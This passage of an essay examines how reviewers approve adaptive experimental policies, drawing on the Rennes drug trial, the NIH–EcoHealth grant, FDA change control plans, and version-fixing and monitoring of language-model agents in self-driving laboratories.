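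50 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) mg

where r is the share of the drug that remains after one day. For various half-lives, this gives:

| Half-life | After the fifth dose (mg) | If dosing continued indefinitely (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 67 | 67 |
| 1 day | 97 | 100 |
| 2 days | 141 | 171 |
| 4 days | 182 | 314 |

A 50 mg daily dose therefore stays within the tested range only if the half-life is a day or less. The expert committee that ANSM set up afterwards said the drug's half-life was long and increased with the dose, but did not publish the measurements. A reviewer who had the measurements could have done this calculation in a few minutes.

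The expert committee also questioned giving healthy people more than 5 mg, since that dose already blocked the target enzyme. Bird and colleagues say the companies should have had this result before deciding on larger single doses, let alone daily ones. But the plan left the analysis of such effects until its last stage.

A second application would have required BIAL to propose doses and defend them with human data. I think this makes the argument for a second review persuasive, provided that the approval names the doses. The review might still not have led to a better decision. It would have come before the first daily dose, so the reviewers could not have seen the disturbed vision in the 10 mg group. They might also have missed the problem, because neither ANSM nor the ethics committee had commented on the first application's conditions for raising the dose, an omission that d'Autume and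 Duhamel regret.

### The coronavirus grant

In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses pose to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which did part of the research. That October the White House paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

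The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, later audited the grant. According to its report, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), NIH officials read EcoHealth's annual report in May 2016 and asked whether the pause covered its planned work. EcoHealth replied that the altered viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and promised to stop at once and tell NIH if any of them grew faster than a set benchmark. In July the officials decided that enhancement was not reasonably anticipated, and they wrote a similar condition into the grant. They were judging a plan and an argument about its likely results, and they relied on the experiments to test that argument.

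The benchmark was a tenfold increase in growth. The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* reports that the condition closely followed wording from EcoHealth's head, Peter Daszak. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright compared this to letting a student set and grade their own homework. The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers may well know best which measurement would reveal a problem, and a tenfold increase was already used as a signal for a second review. The bigger weakness was that EcoHealth also had to decide whether a result met the condition.

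NIH reviewed the grant again in July 2018 under a new framework and again decided not to refer it for outside review. The terms for the grant's fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if growth exceeded the benchmark. EcoHealth's report for that year was due at the end of September 2019. Under the health department's rules, NIH should have followed up within 30 days, but it did not ask for the report until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August, nearly two years late. NIH concluded from the report that growth had exceeded the benchmark and that EcoHealth should have said so immediately. While the report was overdue, NIH had awarded EcoHealth two more grants, one with a similar condition to stop work and notify NIH.

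EcoHealth disputed both the delay and the result. NIH's online system held a draft of the report from July 2019, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that EcoHealth had fully uploaded it then. EcoHealth also said it had described the experiment in its previous annual report, in April 2018, and that nobody at NIH had raised a concern. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment, and said that an annual report was not immediate notification. The Inspector General's office agreed on the second point, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how to notify it or how quickly.

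Daszak argued that the experiment had measured a different quantity from the one in the condition, and that the difference in growth had disappeared by the end. Virologists who spoke to The Intercept rejected both arguments. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research and might have acted sooner if it had taken them. It did not assess the science or decide whose interpretation was right.

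NIH also tried to check the original data. In a letter to EcoHealth, NIH (2022) repeated an earlier request for the laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth had replied that it had no copies, because the Wuhan institute had kept them, and that it had forwarded the request. The grant terms entitled NIH to the records, but this was little use when another organisation held them in another country.

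If EcoHealth's account of its April 2018 report is correct, NIH already had the result when it reviewed the grant that July and did not act on it. If the account is wrong, NIH did not receive the result until 2021. Either way, the condition did not lead to a prompt review.

### What "reasonably anticipated" means

Officials let the grant continue based on a forecast of how likely the experiments were to produce a dangerous result. Some judgement of this kind is unavoidable, because almost any experiment on a microbe could have an unexpected result, and a rule that covered every possibility would stop most microbiology.

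The current US policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued in July, sets a similar test for whether research has "the potential" for a given outcome. The outcome counts if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", for which the policy gives no percentage. The test excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, though it does not require them to be confident that an outcome will happen.

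The answer depends on how much work the reviewer considers at once. Because small risks add up, a whole programme can fail the test even if every experiment in it passes.

The test also sets a minimum likelihood instead of weighing likelihood together with harm. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 has an expected loss of 100, and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 5. A 2 per cent cut-off would count only the second risk, although its expected loss is smaller. The US policy has a separate criterion for whether the consequences could be serious, but its definition can still exclude a catastrophe that is unlikely enough.

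A forecast can also go out of date. Before run 1, a chemist might have said that the reactor was highly unlikely to rise 5 °C above its set temperature. After the 2.1 °C rise in run 5, the chemist would probably be less sure about a run at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L. In an adaptive campaign, someone has to repeat the test as results come in.

Judging an outcome unlikely may also weaken the condition meant to deal with it. Nobody defined "immediately", perhaps because a funder and a researcher who agree that something probably won't happen have little reason to settle who will call whom if it does.

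### The parts of a working trigger

A re-approval trigger needs a measured quantity and a threshold, so that people can agree on whether a result meets it. It also needs someone other than the experimenter to see the result, a deadline for telling them, and a halt that doesn't wait for anyone's decision. Neither programme had all five:

| Part | Rennes | Coronavirus grant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
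| Measured quantity | Severe reactions of the same kind that the companies attributed to the drug | Virus growth, by a measure the parties disputed | Probe temperature minus set temperature |
| Threshold | Four people in one group | Tenfold increase | 5 °C |
| Who sees it | The companies' safety committee | NIH, if EcoHealth reported it | A reviewer outside the team, directly from the log |
| Deadline | None for stopping within a group | "Immediately", undefined | One minute |
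| Halt | Only of dose increases | EcoHealth had to stop its own work | Software stops the feed, keeps cooling and blocks the next run |

The quantity should be something the laboratory records, with the instrument, the comparison and the time of measurement written down. To check the wording, the reviewer can make up ten results and ask the experimenters which would stop the work. If NIH and EcoHealth had done this in 2016, they might have discovered their disagreement about the measure before a real result came in.

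A threshold also has to allow for the time between crossing it and regaining control. In the reactor,

highest rise = threshold + warming rate × delay

as long as the warming rate is steady. Suppose the cooling loses control once the mixture is 8 °C above its set temperature, and the coil takes two minutes to respond. A 5 °C trigger then works only if the mixture is warming by no more than 1.5 °C per minute. At 3 °C per minute, the threshold would have to be 2 °C, which would have stopped run 5 even though that run ended safely. A real runaway also speeds up, so the formula is optimistic. The chemist could accept more false alarms, shorten the delay with a faster coil, or add a second trigger based on the warming rate.

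Delay was a problem in Rennes too. Half of a drug with a two-day half-life is still in the body two days after the last dose, so stopping treatment does not end exposure at once. A trigger for such a drug has to be based on early signs. The disturbed vision in the 10 mg group might have been one, but the protocol left the companies' committee to decide whether the drug was responsible. No formula could have replaced that medical judgement, but an independent doctor could have made it.

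Direct access to the data matters because each person who passes on a result can delay it or interpret it differently. NIH had to get the notebooks through EcoHealth, which had to get them from Wuhan. In a self-driving laboratory, the software can copy every reading to a reviewer as the instrument takes it. The experimenters should not be able to edit the reviewer's copy or stop the copying.

In both programmes, work continued unless somebody stopped it. The sixth dose went ahead at the usual hour, more than ten hours after the first man entered hospital. NIH kept the grant open for almost seven months after the report was due, then terminated it for other reasons. It would have been safer to stop work unless somebody approved continuing. A trial can require a doctor to confirm that everyone in the group is well before the pharmacy releases the next dose, and a funder can withhold new money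 until an official has read the last report. On the reactor, a missing temperature reading should stop the campaign just as a high one does. This will cause some unnecessary stops, but without it a broken probe would disable the trigger.

The laboratory should test the halt before run 1 by giving the software a false reading of 6 °C and checking that the feed closes, the cooling continues and the reviewer gets the message. The Toronto laboratory never tested its emergency stop during its campaign. Someone other than the experimenter should decide whether to restart, after seeing the raw data.

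### Where US policy stands

In May 2025, after an executive order on biological research, NIH stopped accepting applications for what the government calls dangerous gain-of-function research, and announced in its *Implementation Update* that it intended to suspend ongoing funding. The July 2026 policy replaces the 2017 and 2024 policies on risky pathogen research. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if serious harm to society could result. Work that could have such an outcome may receive money only after an independent body reviews it.

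The United States Government has fixed some of the faults in the EcoHealth condition. If research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An investigator who fails to recognise and report such research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. For approved projects, a committee at the institution must check at least once a year that the investigator is following the safety plan.

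But the investigator still makes the first judgement, both before applying for funding and during the work. The 24-hour deadline is of little use if the investigator doesn't recognise the problem, and the policy sets no measured threshold for deciding whether there is one. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of investigators' declarations that the policy does not apply to their work, which should catch some mistakes. Compared with the reactor trigger, the policy has a clear deadline but lacks a common measurement, direct access to results and an automatic halt. A single numerical threshold for all of biology is probably impossible, but the reviewers of an individual project could set one for that project.

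NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects already identified as potentially dangerous will remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The agency's guidance was due in mid-November, but it does not appear to have published it by early December.

Scientists have criticised the policy's wording. According to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter regulation, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks.

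### Bad policies or a bad form of approval

A defender of policy approval can fairly say that neither programme had a policy, meaning a rule that takes the results so far and returns the next experiment. In Rennes, no reviewer could have worked out from the 20 mg group's results that the next dose would be 50 mg. The grant had a plan and a stopping condition, but no rule for choosing what to do next. The reviewers had approved a process that left the important choices to other people.

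Both programmes also had people reviewing results as they came in. The Rennes safety committee approved each dose increase, including the one to 50 mg, and NIH received annual reports. But the Rennes committee had no independent members and did not have the latest blood-level results, and NIH went almost two years without asking for a report. A reviewer who approved every step under the same conditions might not have prevented the failures either.

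Still, the inspectors found that the Rennes protocol followed the usual practice of the time, so its blank spaces were not just an oversight. Sponsors want room to respond to results, and reviewers can't say in advance what the right response will be, so both have a reason to accept words like "available". Policy approval is likely to produce more such gaps unless reviewers refuse to approve protocols that contain them. Two failures can't show how often such gaps lead to harm, since combined trials are common and inquiries examine only the ones that go wrong.

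A self-driving laboratory removes some of these gaps, because a Bayesian optimiser has to return a specific temperature and concentration. But the gaps can return when a language-model agent chooses the experiments. An instruction to "choose the next temperature after considering the available results" leaves as much unspecified as the Rennes protocol did, even though the agent will always produce a number.

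Bird and colleagues recommend approval in stages. They would still allow adaptive designs, but not wholly unspecified doses, and a sponsor would need approval for a protocol change to make an exceptional increase. For the reactor, a reviewer could approve a policy for the first five runs, up to 80 °C, and require a second approval before any hotter run. To get it, the chemist would have to present the 2.1 °C rise in run 5 and name the temperatures for the remaining runs. The second stage could not start until the temperature log for run 5 arrived.

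## Whether the approved policy is the one that runs

A reviewer who approves a policy before run 1 relies on the laboratory still using the same policy at run 10. A campaign can last for days or years, and in that time people have good reasons to change the policy, and some policies change themselves.

### How a policy changes

A laboratory may retrain its network on new results, and the retrained network may respond differently to every history. With a language-model agent, the underlying model may change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that generative tools can give different outputs to similar prompts and can change when the model is updated. A laboratory that rents its model from another company may not control when it is updated.

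Smaller edits can matter just as much. A chemist might delete the sentence "Raise the temperature by at most 10 °C per run" from the reactor agent's prompt because the agent keeps proposing overly cautious experiments. Or a new version of the tool that reads the results might leave out temperature rises, so the agent would choose run 6 without the information that the temperature in run 5 rose 2.1 °C above its set value.

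A new objective can change which experiments a campaign runs, even if the optimiser's code stays the same. The optimiser predicted a yield of 60 per cent at 80 °C and 1.1 mol/L, and 57 per cent at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L. If the first run takes four hours and the second takes two, they would produce 15 and 28.5 percentage points of yield per hour. An optimiser that ignores uncertainty would choose the first run to maximise yield, but the second to maximise yield per hour.

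The software can change without changing the policy. A Bayesian optimiser refits its surrogate model after each run, and a reviewer who approved the optimiser approved the refitting too. The useful test is whether the change follows from the history by a rule that the reviewer has approved. Deleting a sentence from the prompt fails this test, so it counts as a change in the policy.

### A policy that retrains during the campaign

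*Step-DAD* makes retraining part of the method. It begins with a network trained on simulated campaigns, as in Deep Adaptive Design, but holds that training a network for every possible history in advance is "rarely realistic". The procedure is:

1. Train a network on simulated campaigns, as if it were going to choose every experiment.
2. Let it choose the first few real experiments.
3. Use the real results to work out which values of the unknown quantity are still plausible.
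4. Train the network further on simulations that continue from the real history and use only those plausible values.
5. Let the revised network choose the remaining experiments, or repeat steps 3 and 4 later.

The justification is that the information from a campaign splits into two parts:

total expected information = information from the first τ experiments + expected information from the rest, given the results so far

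The first part is fixed after experiment τ, so the best policy for the remaining experiments depends on the results so far, not on the network that led to them.

In one simulated test, the policy had ten measurements to locate a hidden source. The original network, trained for 50,000 steps, gained about 7.04 nats of information. Training it for another 2,500 steps after the sixth measurement raised the total to 7.76, which roughly halves the region where the source could plausibly be. The benefit was larger in a test with 20 questions about how someone weighs money now against more money later. An extra 1,000 training steps after the tenth question, 1 per cent of the original training, raised the gain from 4.78 to 6.71.

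Retraining also helped when the original assumptions were poor. As the true source positions moved further from those used in training, the fixed network's information gain fell almost to zero, while the retrained network still gained some information. But *Step-DAD* doesn't claim to solve the problem of a wrong model, since retraining still relies on the same equations for how the signal behaves.

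If the reviewer approved only the first network in such a case, nobody has approved the policy that chooses measurements 7 to 10. Approving the whole procedure, including the retraining, is approving a policy in the full sense, because the procedure still takes a history and returns the next experiment. The approval then has to specify when the retraining happens, how long it lasts and what data it uses. "Retrain if the results look odd" is not enough, because the policy then depends on what somebody finds odd.

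The reviewer also has to test the whole procedure, with retraining inside every simulated campaign. *Step-DAD* reports worthwhile gains from about a minute of extra computing, so 300 simulated campaigns with one retraining each would add about five hours. Testing only the first network could be misleading. When retraining came after the fourth measurement or later, a network first trained for only 10,000 steps did at least as well as a fixed network trained for 50,000. A laboratory could reasonably submit a mediocre first network, and the reviewer could learn little from its behaviour about the second half of the campaign.

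### A person who changes the strategy

Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory published a system in December 2025 that lets people decide whether to revise the policy. Dailing describes it in *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*. The advisor software analyses results as they arrive and tracks the campaign's progress. If performance declines, it prompts the researchers to choose whether to switch strategy or refine the range of experiments. They can ignore the prompt.

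The team used the advisor with Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne, to develop a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. Its mixed conducting performance was 150 per cent higher than that of materials made with the previous leading technique. The team also identified two structural features linked to better performance. Jie Xu, who led the team, contrasts this approach with keeping one strategy throughout. The 150 per cent figure compares whole methods, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from people changing strategy.

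A reviewer could not have approved this campaign's policy by reading the software, because part of the policy was the researchers' judgement. The reviewer could have approved a short list of strategies and a rule for when the advisor may offer a switch. Simulations could then try every switch at every permitted time. If the reactor campaign has three strategies and allows one switch, after any of runs 3 to 8, the simulations would have to cover three cases without a switch and 36 with one (three starting strategies, two alternatives and six times), which is manageable. Adding a fourth strategy on the day or widening the temperature range would need an amendment.

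The advisor is also a poor substitute for a safety trigger. It prompts people when performance drops, but on the reactor the yield may keep improving until a runaway.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain or improve their software after it goes on sale, and a significant change would normally need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the maker submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can instead approve specified changes in advance. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, though Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020.

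The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It asks for the same three parts as FDA's 2024 version. A self-driving laboratory could write something similar:

| Part | What it contains | Equivalent for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the network once, after run 5 |
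| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks | Simulate 300 campaigns with the new network, and keep the old one if any of them overheats |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how to reduce the risks | Compare the most dangerous run that each network proposes |

The plan can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that need a person. Under the 2024 version, a maker deviates from the plan if it doesn't follow it or can't, for example because the retrained software misses its pass mark. Releasing a significant change outside the plan will probably require a new application, and deviating from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. A maker may always decide not to make a planned change, but changing the plan itself needs FDA's authorisation.

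*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, gives similar advice. Planned changes must stay within the device's original purpose, and the plan needs version control so that everyone knows which version the regulator authorised. Revising the plan will probably require new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor revisions without it.

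IMDRF also wants makers to assess changes both together and separately, and suggests limiting their number. If a plan contains five changes and the maker can introduce any combination of them, there are 32 possible versions of the software. With ten changes, there are 1,024. Testing each change only on its own would leave most of those versions unexamined.

Another problem is that small changes can add up. Suppose software detects 90 per cent of cases, and each update passes if it is no more than 2 points worse than the version before. Five updates could bring it down to 80 per cent without any of them failing. With a fixed minimum of 85 per cent, the third update would fail. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update that avoided this problem. The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under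 an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and the makers also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients. A laboratory that retrains its policy repeatedly should compare each version with the one the reviewer approved, not only with the previous one.

The comparison with medicine does not extend to how changes are tested. Fibresolve's makers could test new software on patients who had not been in its training data. A laboratory exploring a new reaction has no such set of known answers, and usually has to test a revised policy on a simulator that may share the policy's mistakes. Passing that test is therefore weaker evidence than passing Fibresolve's, so it makes sense to keep fixed temperature limits as well.

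### Few makers use these plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not been identified. Writing the plan is one likely barrier, since IMDRF warns that it takes extra time and money before the first sale. Some makers may also not know what they will want to change. Combined protocols in early drug trials needed more amendments than standard ones, which also suggests that changes are hard to predict.

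Other counts differ, although on any of them most devices have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025. The two figures total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Record-keeping may explain part of the difference, because the radiology review found that FDA's database disagreed with individual device summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

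The radiology review's main criticism is about what happens after a change. It scored each plan's public documents out of 8, and the average was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device, or a threshold at which declining performance would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but doctors who use the software can't check.

### What an approval has to fix

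An approval has to fix everything that could lead to a different experiment after the same history, and everything that determines what the history records. It also has to fix when the campaign ends. For a self-driving laboratory, this gives six items:

| Item | What to record | Changes that need an amendment | Changes that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model or optimiser, with settings such as λ | A different version or setting | Retraining by the approved procedure, if the result passes its test |
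| Prompt | The full text the model reads | Any edit to that text | Edits to notes the model never sees |
| Tools | Each tool's version and the data it returns | A new tool, or different data from an old one | Replacing a probe with an identical, calibrated one |
| Objective | What the campaign maximises, and how the laboratory measures it | Any change | None |
| Search space | Materials, quantities and ranges | Any widening | Narrowing it to avoid a danger |
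| Stopping conditions | Budget, triggers, and the number of tests on the data | Removing or loosening any of them | Stopping early |

The last two rows are deliberately one-sided. A chemist who sees a solid on the cooling coil should be able to lower the maximum temperature immediately and tell the reviewer afterwards. The narrower range could remove the control runs, but waiting for permission would be worse.

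Software can enforce much of the list. Before run 1, it calculates a fingerprint of each file, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes even one character. Before every later run, it recalculates the fingerprints and stops the campaign if they don't match. The approved fingerprints must be stored where the researchers can't edit them. In Toronto, the software enforced a budget that had changed outside the approval workflow.

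A strict list could require so many amendments that people look for ways around it, especially in a campaign as long as Snapp and Brown's. To avoid this, the laboratory can include the likely changes in the original application, as in FDA's plans. For example, the reviewer might allow any λ between 0.2 and 1 after simulations at several values in that range. Changing the objective should still require an amendment every time, because the reviewer weighed the campaign's risks against its original objective.

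### Approving a policy that nobody can read

One objection is that a list like this gives a false sense of control over a language-model agent. A reviewer can record the agent's model version and read its whole prompt and still have no idea what it will do at run 6. On this view, reviewers can only test the agent's behaviour, because it has no policy to approve.

An agent with a fixed model, prompt and set of tools does have a policy, though the objection is right that a reviewer cannot read it. The agent has some probability of choosing each experiment after each history, and together these probabilities are its policy, even though nobody can write them down. The reviewer can estimate the probabilities for a particular history by giving the agent that history many times.

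People already approve things they can't read in this way, as medical boards do with surgeons. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that FDA is considering an approach to generative AI devices inspired by how clinicians qualify. The approach would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). The ideas come from an August 2026 discussion paper, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

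The comparison with clinicians is imperfect because a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, even after the agent has passed an examination. FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A laboratory can run the model on its own computers or require a contract that keeps one version available for the whole campaign.

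The laboratory can also test for changes. Suppose that, given a particular history, the approved agent has a 2 per cent chance of proposing a run above 90 °C. Each morning, the laboratory replays that history 100 times and stops the campaign if six or more of the proposed runs are above 90 °C. An unchanged agent would fail this test about 1.5 per cent of the time. If an update has raised the chance to 10 per cent, the test will detect the change 94 per cent of the time, but if the chance has only doubled, to 4 per cent, the test will miss it about four times in five. The test also covers only one history.

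Keeping the version fixed is more important for an agent than for a policy that people can read. If someone changes one line of a decision table, the reviewer can see which experiments it affects, but after a one-word change to an agent's prompt, the reviewer has to repeat the tests because the old results describe an agent that is no longer running.

The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for careful monitoring afterwards. That could suit the food-colouring robot, where a bad choice wastes a few drops of dye, but is much less suitable for the reactor, which may burst after the first bad choice.

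A laboratory can sometimes avoid the problem by having the agent write its policy as a program, as in Möller and colleagues' system. A reviewer could approve that program, record its hash, and treat any later revision by the agent as an amendment that needs approval first. The agent would be less able to respond to odd results, but the reviewer would have a rule to read and simulate.
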